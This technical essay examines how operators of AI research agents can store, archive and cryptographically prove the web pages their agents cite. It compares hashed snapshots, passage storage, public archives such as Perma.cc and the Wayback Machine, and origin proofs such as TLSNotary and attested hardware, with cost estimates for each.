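Bernstein's *Research activities*, a page of documentation for a program that schedules AI agents, describes a system that keeps full pages and hashes together. The evidence for how it works is the project's own documentation, not an outside test. A research task runs like this:

1. The program fetches a page, computes its SHA-256 hash and stores the page under that hash, as if the hash were its file name.
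2. The model drafts claims, each with a quotation and the source it came from.
3. The program attaches the hash of the stored page to each quotation. It rejects the report if any claim has no citation, if a quotation is empty, or if the program never fetched the source.
4. At any later time, the operator can run a command that reloads every cited page, computes its hash again and searches it for the quotation. The command needs no internet connection.

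For the bus fare, the stored citation would have four fields:

```
claim_id           c1
quote              Single ticket 2.40
source_ref         https://transit.example/fares
page_content_hash  sha256:9b41...
```

If somebody edits the stored page, the command reports that the hashes no longer match and names the affected claim. Step 3 also blocks most fabricated URLs.

According to the documentation, the program stores the page exactly as it arrived and looks for the quotation there. In the server's HTML, "Single ticket" and "2.40" are in separate table cells with code between them, so the command wouldn't find "Single ticket 2.40" even though visitors can read it. The operator would have to store the extracted text instead of the HTML or alongside it.

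A check can also succeed when the page doesn't support the claim. In the documentation's sample, the claim is that a software release "ships an optional free-threaded build", and the quotation is only "free-threaded build". A page announcing that the release has no free-threaded build would pass too. Longer quotations reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Someone who can replace the page, the hash and the report together can make them agree. Bernstein also records the hashes in a chained log, in which every entry depends on the one before, but how much this helps depends on who controls the log. The log contains only hashes, and the pages are stored alongside it. If the operator deletes the pages, each citation is left with only a quotation and a hash that has nothing to be compared to.

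### Keeping part of a page

In *The Citation URL That Resolved But No Longer Said What the Model*, a blog post for software developers, Pan argues for storing the smallest passage that still contains the claim. Whole pages take up more space, and they add text to the audit that the model never used. They may also contain personal information or paywalled text, which the operator becomes responsible for by keeping a copy.

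The trouble is that a short passage can hide a misquotation. Suppose the text of the fares page had been:

```
Visitors
Single ticket 2.60
Residents with a city card
Single ticket 2.40
```

The agent reports that a single ticket costs 2.40, and the stored passage, "Single ticket 2.40", matches. Only the heading above that passage shows that the agent took the wrong price. An agent that misunderstands a page will usually pick the passage that fits its misunderstanding, so its mistake also determines which text is kept as evidence.

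Keeping 500 characters on either side of the passage would solve this case, because a checker would see both headings. But the words that change a passage's meaning may be further away, for example in an introduction stating that last year's prices follow. A claim that something is absent has no passage to keep. Keeping the complete extracted text covers all these cases, provided that the operator saves what the model received. Pan suggests fetching the passage when the agent issues the citation, but the page may differ on this second visit.

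An operator that keeps only a passage has another difficulty. The hash in its log covers the whole page, and nobody can test part of a page against it. A Merkle tree, which Aturban and colleagues used to find out which file on a page had changed, gets around this by hashing a page in pieces. For the four lines above, the operator's program would proceed as follows:

1. It hashes each line separately.
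2. It joins the first two hashes and hashes the result, and does the same with the last two.
3. It joins these two new hashes, hashes them once more and enters the final value in the log.

To prove that "Single ticket 2.40" was the fourth line, the operator needs that line, the hash of the third line and the combined hash of the first two. A checker can compute the final value from these and compare it with the log. For a page of 128 paragraphs, seven extra hashes (224 bytes in all) are enough. Each piece needs its own random value, because short lines are otherwise easy to guess from their hashes. The method proves that the passage was on the page without revealing the heading about city cards.

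Another compromise is to keep full pages for the sources the agent cites and hashes for everything else it reads. This suits readers who only want to check a report's citations. But they couldn't tell whether the agent had left out a page it had read that contradicted its conclusion, because the hash would show only that the agent had opened the page, not what the page said. The operator also has to keep every page until the report is finished, because it doesn't know which ones the agent will cite.

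Finally, an operator can keep everything for a while and then delete it. Pan argues that a snapshot should last as long as the answers that cite it. A company that has to keep its agent's answers for seven years but deletes the snapshots after 30 days will have nothing to defend them with for most of that time. The hashes can stay after deletion, with random values where the text is sensitive. If several reports share one stored copy, the operator must keep it until the last report expires.

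### What storage costs

Rao and colleagues found that OpenAI's research agent cited 41.2 web addresses per question and Google's cited 113.1. An operator that saves only cited pages can start from these figures when estimating how many pages it will store. An agent usually reads more pages than it cites, so an operator that saves every page read would need a higher estimate.

Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that Common Crawl's latest collection holds 2.14 billion pages. Dividing the collection's total sizes by that number gives an average of 185 KB per page uncompressed, 44 KB as compressed WARC files and 3 KB as compressed extracted text. For uncompressed text, Anthropic's estimate of 10 kB per page is adequate.

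A full capture also includes images, scripts and fonts. According to HTTP Archive's *Page Weight*, the median page other than a homepage came to 2 MB on a desktop computer in July 2025. The median homepage was 2.86 MB, of which only 22 KB was HTML.

Cloudflare's *R2 pricing* gives a rate of $0.015 per gigabyte per month for standard online storage. For compressed HTML and 41.2 pages, the calculation is:

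- One report: 41.2 × 44 KB = 1.8 MB
- A million reports: about 1,800 GB
- One year: 1,800 × $0.015 × 12 = about $330

The table gives the results for 41.2 and 113.1 pages per report.

| What the operator keeps | Size per page | Size per report | One year's storage, one report | One year's storage, a million reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, uncompressed | 10 KB | 0.4 to 1.1 MB | $0.00007 to $0.0002 | $74 to $204 |
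| Text, compressed | 3 KB | 0.12 to 0.34 MB | $0.00002 to $0.00006 | $22 to $61 |
| HTML, uncompressed | 185 KB | 7.6 to 21 MB | $0.0014 to $0.0038 | $1,400 to $3,800 |
| HTML, compressed | 44 KB | 1.8 to 5 MB | $0.0003 to $0.0009 | $330 to $900 |
| Full capture | 2 MB | 82 to 226 MB | $0.015 to $0.041 | $15,000 to $41,000 |

The full capture has only one row because the 2 MB measures data as sent over the network, where most of it was already compressed. Uncompressed, it would be considerably larger. For example, HTTP Archive mentions that Amazon's British site sent 423 KB of scripts that unpacked to 1,721 KB.

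The last row is probably too low, because storage bills depend on the average page size, and a few pages with long videos pull that average well above the median. All the sizes are for the web in general, and agents may cite longer pages or more PDFs. The prices also leave out the computing time for browser captures, which may matter more than the disk space.

Deduplication means storing identical files only once, which is easy if each file's name is its hash. How much it saves depends on how often reports cite the same sites, which none of these sources measures. If half the data in the full captures were already in storage, the annual cost would fall to between $7,400 and $20,000. Scripts and fonts are good candidates because a site tends to use the same ones on many pages. HTML often can't be deduplicated, because a new session value or timestamp makes each copy unique. Extracted text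 should deduplicate better than HTML, but it costs so little to store that the saving hardly matters.

For small files, write fees can exceed the price of storage. Cloudflare charges $4.50 per million write operations, so saving every page as a separate file would cost between $185 and $509 for a million reports, about eight times the price of storing the compressed text for a year. Packing each report's pages into one file reduces the fees to $4.50 but loses most of the benefit of deduplication.

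*Amazon S3*, AWS's price page for its storage service, shows similar pricing traps. In some cheaper classes, AWS bills every file as if it were at least 128 KB, about the size of the compressed text of a whole report with 41 links. In Deep Archive, a class for rarely opened data, it adds 40 KB of billable data to each file. At list prices for September 2026, a 3 KB text would cost about three times as much to store there as in standard storage, even though the price per gigabyte is less than a twentieth of the standard price.

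Copyright and privacy are better reasons than cost for keeping passages instead of the whole text. Storing the compressed text for seven years costs less than a twentieth of a cent per report. Full captures cost between 10 and 29 cents per report over the same period, so storing them would cost more than the model, as Pan imagines a finance department discovering, only if the reports were very cheap to produce.

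### The options compared

The costs below are for storing a million reports for a year, with 41.2 to 113.1 cited pages each, at the same price. They assume 200 bytes for a log entry, 300 for a passage and 1,000 for the context around it. The options that keep text also need the log entries. The last column ranks the options by how much of other people's material the operator holds, because legal limits vary by country.

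Of these options, keeping a compressed copy of the text the model received is the best minimum for cited pages. Also keeping the server's HTML costs only a few hundred dollars more.

| Option | Cost | What a checker can test | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-only log | $1.50 to $4 | Whether a copy from elsewhere is identical | Lowest, but short texts can be guessed without a random value |
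| Cited passages | $2 to $6 | Whether the report matches the quoted words | Low |
| Passages with context | $10 to $26 | Also whether nearby text changes the meaning | Low to moderate |
| Extracted text of cited pages | $22 to $61 | Whether the agent misreported anything it received from them | Moderate, including any personal data in the text |
| Text and HTML of cited pages | $350 to $960 | Also whether extraction or shortening caused the error | Higher, including hidden code and session data |
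| Full capture of cited pages, hashes for the rest | $15,000 to $41,000, plus a few dollars for the hashes | Also how the cited pages looked; for the rest, only whether a copy matches | Highest for cited pages, lowest for the rest |
| Any of these, with the text deleted after a period | In proportion to the time kept | Everything above until deletion, then only whether a copy matches | Falls sharply at deletion |

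## Can public web archives hold the copies?

A public web archive can hold copies of many of the pages an agent cites, and the agent's operator can't edit a copy that someone else stores. But an archive saves what its own software receives on a separate visit, which may differ from what the agent read. By spring 2026, hundreds of news sites had restricted the Internet Archive's access, so the operator's copy of their pages may be the only one.

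### How on-demand archiving works

An archive's crawlers collect pages on the archive's own schedule, and they may miss the fares page or reach it months late. With on-demand archiving, a person or program that wants to cite a page asks the archive to save it straight away. For the bus fare, this could go as follows:

1. At 09:14 on 3 March the agent fetches the fares page and reads 2.40.
2. The agent cites the page in its report, and the operator's program sends the address to the archive.
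3. The archive's software visits the page and stores what it receives.
4. The archive returns a link to the stored copy, and the program prints it next to the original link.

In May the reader finds 2.60 on the live page, then opens the second link and sees 2.40, without having to ask the operator for anything.

### Perma.cc

The Harvard Library Innovation Lab develops Perma.cc, and a consortium of libraries administers it. The copies become part of the participating libraries' permanent collection, according to Perma.cc's *FAQ*. According to its *Perma Records & Links*, the service stores a WARC file and a screenshot of each page, then shows the result to the user, who can check it. It does not save the pages that the cited page links to.

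If Perma.cc fails to capture a page, the user can upload an image or a PDF instead. An operator's upload is no more independent than a file on the operator's own server, because Perma.cc did not make the copy. Perma.cc marks such files as user uploads in the data it provides to other programs, and a checker should look for that mark.

Users can delete a record only within 24 hours of making it, but they can make it private later. An operator that had misreported the fare could therefore hide the record from the reader in May, but couldn't destroy it. Other records are private from the start because the website has used a setting meant for Perma.cc to opt out of public display. The libraries still keep these copies, but only the account holder and the responsible organisation and library can open them.

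Perma.cc is free for members of universities whose libraries take part, and for state and federal courts in the United States. Anyone else gets ten trial links and then needs a subscription. *Accounts and Usage Plans* lists monthly subscriptions of $10 for 10 links, $25 for 100 and $100 for 500, and companies that want accounts for their staff have to ask for a price.

At Perma.cc's cheapest listed rate, 20 cents a link, archiving one report from OpenAI's research agent would cost about $8 and one from Google's about $23, based on the 41.2 and 113.1 links per report that Rao and colleagues counted. The 500-link subscription would cover 12 reports a month from OpenAI's agent or four from Google's. An operator can store full captures of the same pages itself for 1.5 to 4.1 cents a year per report, so Perma.cc makes sense for a few important reports but not for a mass product.

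Perma.cc's *Terms of Service* (2019) give no guarantee of permanence and reserve the right to delete copies or end the service at any time, although its introductory page promises links "that will never break". The FAQ mentions a contingency plan for the existing data if the service has to close.

### Save Page Now

The Wayback Machine's Save Page Now feature lets anyone enter an address in a form and receive a permanent link to the stored page, according to Internet Archive's *Save Pages in the Wayback Machine*. It saves one page with its images and styling, and it fails on some sites, including those that prohibit crawling.

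Programs can make the same request through an interface that Banos (2022), in *Save Page Now 2 Public API Docs Draft*, describes in detail. The Internet Archive may have changed the limits since, but in April 2022 they were:

- 100,000 captures a day for a user with an account and 4,000 for one without
- 12 captures at the same time with an account and 6 without
- 10 captures a day of any one address, counting all users together
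- two minutes for a whole capture, of which the browser could spend 50 seconds on the page

At 100,000 captures a day, one account could archive the links of roughly 880 research reports with 113 links each, or 2,400 with 41 links each. The practical limit may be much lower. The documentation for palewi.re's *savepagenow*, a small program that sends requests to the service, lists a maximum of six captures a minute with an account. At that rate, archiving the links takes about 19 minutes for a report with 113 and seven minutes for one with 41, so the account could cover only about 76 to 210 reports a day.

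If the Wayback Machine already has a copy of a page less than 30 minutes old, it returns that copy by default instead of making a new one. A request sent at 09:15 could return a copy made at 08:50, before the agent's visit. The operator can shorten this period, and should in any case record the time of the copy, which is part of its address. The interface also accepts a cookie or password for pages behind a login. Operators should be very careful with this option, because the archive is public and the stored page might show a customer's account.

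| | Perma.cc | Save Page Now |
|---|---|---|
| Who can save a page | Account holders | Anyone, with higher limits for account holders |
| Price | Free through universities and courts, otherwise from 20 cents a link | Free |
| What it stores | WARC file and screenshot | Page with its embedded files, screenshot on request |
| Who can open the copy | Everyone, unless it is private | Everyone, unless the archive excludes the site |
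| Main limit for an operator | Number of links and non-commercial use | Capture rate and sites that block the archive |

### May an AI agent use these services?

Perma.cc and Save Page Now both let programs save pages automatically, and Perma.cc accepts a list of addresses at once. Neither Perma.cc's 2019 terms nor the 2022 guide to Save Page Now mentions AI agents, so an operator has to work out from the general rules whether its agent may use either service.

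Perma.cc's rules are stricter. They allow only non-commercial scholarship, research, reporting, criticism and commentary. The page must be free to the public without registration, and someone must cite it in one of these kinds of work. A historian whose agent helps with a literature review probably meets these conditions. A company that sells agents' reports probably doesn't, but Perma.cc also offers paid plans to law firms and publishers, so the boundary is unclear and the company should ask Perma.cc first.

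The citation rule also delays the capture, because the operator has to wait for the draft to know which pages the report cites. In a long research task, the archive could capture a page an hour or more after the agent read it.

Save Page Now's guide has no such rule. It describes the purpose as saving a page "for use as a trusted citation in the future". The Internet Archive asks users who need more than the daily limit to contact it. Some agents can already use the service directly. Claude Marketplaces, a directory of add-ons for Claude, lists a connector that lets an agent save a web page in the Wayback Machine. An outside developer wrote the connector, so it isn't evidence that the Internet Archive approves of this use.

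Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, describes the archive as "built for human readers" and says his team limits request rates and watches for scraping, according to the Internet Archive. An operator that reads thousands of archived pages a day to check them could be restricted by these measures, even if it has permission to save pages.

A public archive may also reveal what somebody is working on. If a company's agent investigates a possible takeover and saves 40 pages about the target within ten minutes, the captures could hint at the deal. Perma.cc publishes a feed of its most recent public links. Private records avoid this problem, but readers can't open them.

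### The archive makes its own visit

An archive's copy is a second observation of the page, made by an organization with no stake in the agent's report. If the operator's snapshot and the archive's copy both show 2.40 for a single ticket, the operator is very unlikely to have invented or edited the snapshot, because it would also have had to get the false price onto the transit company's website or into the archive.

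A mismatch is much harder to interpret. Suppose the snapshot shows a price of 2.40 and the archive's copy, made 40 minutes later, shows 2.60. The company may have raised the price in between. The site may have sent the agent and the archive different pages, because of regional prices or cloaking. Or the operator may have altered its snapshot. The archive's copy can't show which of these happened, because it records only what the site sent to the archive.

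An archive may also store a useless copy. Some websites respond to unfamiliar programs with a test to check that the visitor is human, and if the server sends that test with a success code, there is no obvious reason for Save Page Now to reject it. The report's archive link would then work but lead to the test instead of the cited page.

The archive's separate visit to the page is an advantage when the agent's tool supplied an outdated copy from a search engine. If the outdated copy lists a price of 2.40 and the archive's copy of the live page lists 2.60, an operator that compares the two before publishing the report can correct the price.

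This comparison is easy to automate. Once the archive has made its copy, the operator's program searches it for the stored quotation. If the passage is there, the program adds the archive link to the report. If not, it can try once more and, if that fails, leave out the link and record the difference. Without this check, an archive link may make a correct citation look false.

As with Scoop, an operator can close the gap by having the archive save the page first and then giving the model the text from that capture. Perma.cc makes this fairly simple because account holders can download the WARC file. But the method is slow. Under the 2022 limits, Save Page Now can take two minutes to save a single page, and the archive would have to save every page the agent reads, most of which the report may never cite. Perma.cc's citation rule is also an obstacle. The method suits a short list of important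 sources better than an open-ended search.

### News sites that keep the archive out

An archive can't help with pages it isn't allowed to save. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, counted 241 news sites that disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers (cited in Fortune by Lozo, 2026). In May Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States alone that limited the archive's access (quoted in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*).

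The two counts cover different groups of sites, so the difference between them doesn't measure the increase, although Techdirt describes the second figure as a steep rise in the number of news outlets. A single owner can also account for a large part of such a count. USA Today Co.'s decision to block the archive affected hundreds of local newspapers, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*.

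For the May analysis, Nieman Lab used a large database of robots.txt files from news sites around the world, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. These files are only a rough guide to what the archive has lost, because a site that disallows one of the archive's crawlers may still admit another. The New York Times uses technical measures beyond robots.txt to keep the archive out, according to the digital rights group EFF (2026).

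The Guardian lets the Internet Archive's crawler in, so a count of sites that block the crawler would miss it. But it keeps its articles out of the archive's programming interface and filters them from the Wayback Machine's public pages, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). A reader can't check a citation against an article that the archive holds but doesn't display. The Financial Times has most of its stories behind a paywall, so usually only its free ones reach the Wayback Machine, as Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* notes.

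The publishers fear that AI companies will take articles from the archive instead of from the publishers' own sites, where the publishers can refuse access or charge for it. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, called the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource" but argued that the big AI companies and many smaller ones will end up with whatever is in it.

The Internet Archive calls these concerns unfounded. It cites Nieman Lab reporter Andrew Deck, who found that many publishers had acted as a precaution and that none could name an AI company that had taken their articles from the archive. That doesn't rule out such copying, which publishers would have trouble detecting because the requests go to the archive's servers instead of theirs. The archive's better argument is that it limits and monitors bulk access, though outsiders can't easily judge how well that works.

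EFF objects that blocking the archive won't stop AI companies and will damage the historical record. Blocking may also hurt publishers. Graham recalls a senior researcher at The New York Times telling him that the Wayback Machine had material the newspaper couldn't find in its own archives. If an agent misquotes an article that the newspaper has since edited, an outside copy of the original could help the newspaper prove the misquotation.

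A block can also affect copies that already exist. A tutorial from Aarhus University warns that the Internet Archive applies such blocks retroactively, so a saved page may later become unavailable, and it recommends keeping a local copy as well. An archive link that worked when an agent's report was published may therefore stop working because of a decision by the cited website.

### An archive that altered its copies

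An outside archive protects a copy from the operator, but the reader then has to trust the archive. In February 2026 Wikipedia's editors found that archive.today, an on-demand archive also known as archive.is, had altered some of its stored pages. Wikipedia had almost 700,000 links to the site at the time.

After a blogger wrote about the unknown person or people behind archive.today, the site began using its visitors' browsers to flood the blog with requests. While Wikipedia's editors were discussing whether to keep linking to the site, some presented evidence that its operators had also inserted the blogger's name into archived pages. The editors decided to deprecate archive.today, which meant adding no new links and replacing or removing the old ones.

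Editors who wanted to keep the links pointed out that many articles depended on them. Archive.today often had copies of pages that other archives had missed or could not save, and without a copy nobody could verify the statements that cited those pages. Their opponents replied that other sources or archives could replace most of the links.

The dissenting editors had a reasonable point about individual pages, since the known changes concerned the site's own quarrel and its copy of a transit company's fares was probably accurate. But a reader can't confirm this from the copy alone. Once an archive has shown that it is willing to edit stored pages, each of its copies needs support from another source, and the pages that only archive.today had saved had no such support.

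If an operator had kept its own text of such a page, a checker could have compared it with the archive's copy. Having both copies guards against either the operator or the archive editing its own.

An archived page can also look different even when its stored files haven't changed. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner (2017), in *Rewriting History*, showed that outsiders could influence what visitors saw on some pages in the Wayback Machine without breaking into the archive. If a stored page requested a file from the live web, or one that the archive had never saved, somebody who controlled that file's address could supply new content for the page.

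One remedy is for the archive to tell the reader's browser to load nothing from outside the archive. This blocks files from the live web, but it doesn't help if the archive itself later saves a hostile file under the missing address. The researchers also built a browser extension that warned users about such content. When a page shows something surprising, as the mismatched CNN homepages did, a checker's main precaution is to look at the dates of its separate files.

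### When an archive closes, and what several archives add

WebCite, an archive that let scholars save the pages they cited, stopped accepting new captures in 2019. An operator that had relied on it would have had to rewrite its software and store new copies elsewhere. Perma.cc's terms allow it to stop accepting new captures too, and the Wayback Machine depends on a single nonprofit organisation.

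Saving each page in two or three archives reduces this risk and makes tampering much harder to hide. If the fares page is in both the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc, someone who wanted to change 2.40 to 2.60 would have to change both copies. If the two copies differ, a checker at least knows that something needs explaining, and a third copy may show which one is the exception. Perma.cc's public records are available through Memento, a framework for accessing archived web pages, which makes it easier to look for them alongside copies from other archives.

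Using more archives helps less with the other problems. They all visit the page after the agent does. They also tend to run automated browsers in data centres, so a website that treats such visitors differently may send all of them the same unrepresentative page. Three matching copies would then look like strong evidence of what a person saw, even though they were not. Archives may also have ties to one another. A Virginia Tech library guide describes Perma.cc as a partner of the Internet Archive, so an operator should check that two copies are held by separate custodians before counting them as two.

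### When a public archive is enough

For a public page that rarely changes, an archive link can be enough, provided the operator has confirmed that the archived copy contains the cited passage. A reader checking whether the transit company really charged 2.40 needs only an independent copy of the page from the same morning, not the text that reached the model. Archive links suit a student or small organisation that runs an agent now and then and doesn't want to maintain its own archive.

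The operator needs its own copy whenever a public archive can't capture the page as the agent saw it. This happens with pages behind a login or paywall, sites that block archives, and pages that differ between visitors. The operator also needs its own copy to explain an error or check a claim that something is absent, because both depend on what the model received.

An operator that publishes many reports should therefore always save the text the model received, and use the archive to keep an additional copy of cited pages that are open to the public. It should request the archive's copy as soon as it knows that the report will cite the page, because the page could change before the archive copies it. A second archive is worth using for reports that people are likely to dispute.

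## Can anyone prove what the website served?

An operator that records its encrypted connection to a website still can't prove to anyone else what the site sent. The site could solve this by signing its pages, but most sites have little reason to. Without a signature, an outside party has to take part in the fetch or repeat it, and readers have to trust that party.

### Why an encrypted connection leaves no proof

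Most web pages travel over TLS, the encryption behind addresses that start with "https". When a connection opens, the server identifies itself with a certificate and a digital signature. The server and the visitor then agree on shared secret keys. The sender uses a key to compute a short tag for each piece of data, and the recipient repeats the calculation to check that nobody altered the data on the way.

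A toy tag shows the weakness. Suppose the tag is the sum of the characters' ASCII numbers, as in the toy hash, plus a secret key of 1,000. The transit company's server sends "2.60" with the tag 1,198. The operator's software uses its copy of the key to compute the same tag. It reasonably accepts the price, because only the server has the other copy of the key.

But the operator can also write "2.40" and compute the matching tag, 1,196. Someone who later receives the recording and the key can't tell which end of the connection produced the tag. Anyone with the key can easily produce a real tag, though forging one without it is practically impossible. The sender of a message can therefore deny having sent it, as Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues point out in *TLS-N* (2018).

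The server signs the setup of the connection but not the page, so its signature doesn't help prove what the website served. A saved certificate, such as the ones Scoop attaches to its captures, is even weaker evidence, because the server gives the same certificate to every visitor.

### Pages signed by the website

A digital signature on the page itself would settle the matter, because only the site holds the private key. Yasskin (2020), in *Signed HTTP Exchanges*, a draft standard from Google, describes how this could work:

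1. The server computes a hash of the page and puts it in a response header.
2. It signs the address, the headers, a start date and an end date.
3. Anyone who receives the file checks the signature against the site's certificate, and the page against the hash.

A reader would have to trust only the transit company and whoever issued its certificate. But the signature can be valid for at most seven days. If the company signed the fares page on 3 March, a browser would reject the file after 10 March. A reader in May could still check the signature mathematically, but someone who stole the private key in April could have forged one dated 3 March. A trusted timestamp from that first week would rule out such a forgery.

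Chrome adopted the format in 2019, although other browser makers had not committed to supporting it, according to Chromium's *Intent to Ship*. Can I use's *Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)* notes that Firefox doesn't support it and that Mozilla considers it harmful. The draft expired in January 2021. Cloudflare used to offer signed exchanges to its customers, but it switched them off in October 2025 and declared the feature ended in June 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026).

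*HTTP Message Signatures*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny, is a more general standard that is still current. A server chooses which parts of a response to sign, and the signature covers the page only if those parts include a hash of it. Where a checker finds the right key depends on the application, so a valid signature doesn't by itself show that the transit company made it. The standard also allows tags made with a shared key to be used as signatures, and these have the same weakness as TLS.

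Chrome versions 141 and later can check signed responses, according to Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025). But the feature is for scripts and other files that a page depends on, so it gives a transit company no reason to sign its fares page.

Ritzdorf and colleagues instead built signing into TLS. With their extension, TLS-N, the server keeps a running hash of everything the two sides send, and records the order of the messages and the time the session began. When the visitor asks for evidence, the server signs this record. The visitor can then use it to build a proof, leaving out passwords or cookies. The proof includes the request as well as the response, so it would show that 2.40 was the answer to a request for current fares, not last year's.

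In a peer-reviewed evaluation, Ritzdorf and colleagues found that the extension added less than 1.5 milliseconds per request for responses of up to 10 KB. But every cited website would have to install it. A later conference paper, *ROSEN* (2021), also objects that earlier designs make a server provide evidence for everything it sends in a session, which a cautious company might refuse to do.

### A notary inside the connection

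TLSNotary, an open-source project, works with websites that have changed nothing. An outside party, the notary, joins the connection so that the operator never holds the complete keys. In the toy example, the operator might hold 380 of the key and the notary the other 620. The operator can't compute a tag for "2.40" alone, because it doesn't know the full number to add. A session goes roughly like this:

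1. The operator connects to the transit company's server. The operator and the notary set up the encryption together using multi-party computation, a technique for calculating with secret numbers that neither side shows the other.
2. The server sends the page. The two parties process it jointly, but only the operator can read it.
3. The notary signs a commitment, a value that fixes the content of the exchange without revealing it.
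4. In May the operator shows the reader the page, or part of it. The reader checks it against the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

*DECO* (2019) describes another protocol that needs neither the website's cooperation nor special hardware.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (April 2026) describes a faster variant. The notary passes the encrypted traffic between the operator and the site and keeps a record of it. The operator holds the keys this time, but it can't change the price afterwards, because the notary already has the encrypted page and the server's tags. The operator then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that its keys belong to the recorded session without revealing the keys.

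Proxy mode requires more trust, because an attacker who could reroute the notary's connection could send it to a fake website. The connection to the site also comes from the notary's network address instead of the operator's, and many sites block visitors from data centres.

With either variant, the proof fully convinces only the party that took part in the session, as TLSNotary (2026) explains. The reader in May didn't take part, and has to trust that the notary didn't collude with the operator. A proof from a notary that the operator runs therefore wouldn't convince a sceptical reader. TACEO, a vendor in this field, recommends using several notaries, so that one dishonest notary would not be enough to fake a proof.

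TLSNotary isn't finished. It supports TLS 1.2 but not the newer TLS 1.3, so it can't handle sites that accept only 1.3. According to its roadmap, PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, has paused work on TLS 1.3 and plans a production-ready release for the second half of 2026.

### What notarising a page costs

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports timings for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response. The timings are averages of ten runs on simulated networks, and nobody outside the project has reviewed them.

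| Connection | Joint computation | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

Real pages are larger, averaging 44 KB of compressed HTML in Common Crawl's collection. For a 51 KB response over a fast connection, TLSNotary measured 2.6 seconds in proxy mode and about twice that with joint computation. Either delay is tolerable for one page in a research task that takes many minutes.

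Data is the bigger burden. Joint computation uploads about 30 MB before the connection to the website opens. For the 41.2 to 113.1 links in a typical research report, this adds up to 1.2 to 3.4 GB, about 15 times the size of full captures of the same pages. The operator also doesn't know in advance which pages the report will cite, so it would have to notarise everything the agent reads.

Much of this effort is unnecessary for a public page like the bus fares, because the heavy computation serves to keep the page secret from the notary. TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) mentions a less demanding method for operators that don't need to hide any of the response. The project's FAQ recommends using a simpler intermediary instead for public data, which doesn't need TLSNotary's privacy features. An outside party could fetch the fares page and sign what it receives. A reader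 would have to trust that party not to collude with the operator, just as they would have to trust a notary.

### Fetching in attested hardware

Readers don't have to trust an operator as much if it runs the fetching program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that is supposed to keep out even the computer's owner. The processor issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program inside. The program fetches the page and signs it with a key that never leaves the sealed area. A reader can then check that the attestation matches published code and that the signature matches the page.

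The reader now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the seal. An operator that owns the machine is well placed to attack the seal, so a cautious reader would prefer hardware housed by someone else.

The preprint *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) compares attested hardware with TLSNotary for AI agents. Its timings are for calls to language models, not page fetches. A direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds, compared with 1.97 seconds through an attested proxy and 2.46 seconds with TLSNotary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the call with TLSNotary took 6.61 seconds, because each request repeats all the earlier messages.

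Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that uses both methods. It fetches public market data, much as a research agent fetches a web page, and does so through an attested proxy. Its calls to the model contain secret access keys, so it notarises those instead.

Their set-up also limited how much data could be notarized. The public notary they tested accepted at most 16 KB of received data per session, too little for an average page's HTML. A notary they ran themselves accepted 64 KB, but an operator that runs its own notary gives up the independence that makes a notary useful.

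Notarising the call to the model helps with citations because the request contains the text that the model received. The proof would show that "Single ticket 2.40" was in that text. However, at 10 KB of text per page, 64 KB holds only six pages.

An operator that rents a fetching tool can notarise only its connection to the tool's provider. The proof would show that Anthropic's server returned 2.40, for example, but the reader would have to trust Anthropic about what the transit company sent. The proof is still useful if the reader suspects the operator but not the provider.

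*VET Your Agent* also acknowledges that its design could let an operator present an old proof as a new one. A genuine proof from February, when the fare was still 2.40, might support a false claim about March. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or values from a randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers. A record that contains the beacon's number for 3 March can't be older than that day. Web servers also normally put the date in their response headers, so a reader should be wary of a proof in which the operator has hidden the date.

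*Notarized Agents* (2026), another preprint, addresses the same risk that an operator can quietly rewrite its agent's logs. It proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should attest to that request. When an agent fetches a page, that service is the website, so the proposal also faces the problem of getting websites to take part.

### Asking several parties to fetch the page

An operator can also ask other organisations to fetch the same page, which requires no special protocols or hardware. When the agent reads a price of 2.40, the operator's program sends the page's address to three services run by unconnected organisations. Each service fetches the page and signs the text along with the time. A reader might accept the price if at least two of the three copies contain it. An operator would then have to corrupt two services to pass off a false price.

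This takes three ordinary page requests, and public archives can make some of them. The program should compare the cited passage, not the files' hashes.

Such a comparison is the only one of these methods that provides evidence of what other visitors saw. It is weaker evidence of what the agent itself received. If all three services report 2.60, the operator may still have received 2.40, for the same reasons that an archive's copy can differ from a snapshot. The services also can't open a page behind a login unless the operator gives them its password.

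### What an origin proof leaves open

Even if the operator can prove conclusively that the transit company's server sent "Single ticket 2.40" on 3 March, the agent's citation may still be misleading. Bus drivers may already have been charging 2.60 that day, or the site may have shown 2.60 to everyone except visitors from data centres. The agent may also have received the page but taken its figure from somewhere else. Because a certificate shows only who controls an address, a fraudulent site with a similar name could produce equally conclusive proof that it sent an invented fare.

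Some pages need more than one proof. If a script loads the price, the operator has to notarise the price file as well as the HTML. If the agent's tool supplied a copy from a search engine's cache, a notary can't prove what the transit company served, because the tool didn't connect to the company's website.

Hiding parts of a page can mislead readers in the same way as storing only a short passage. An operator could reveal "Single ticket 2.40" but hide the heading that limits this price to residents, and the proof would still be valid. For a public page, a reader should insist on seeing the whole response.

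### Which citations justify the cost

An origin proof is usually unnecessary. For an ordinary public page, if the stored text and an archive's copy contain the same passage, the reader has evidence that the operator could not easily have made up alone. An origin proof would add delay and new software to prevent fraud that few operators would attempt over something as minor as a bus fare.

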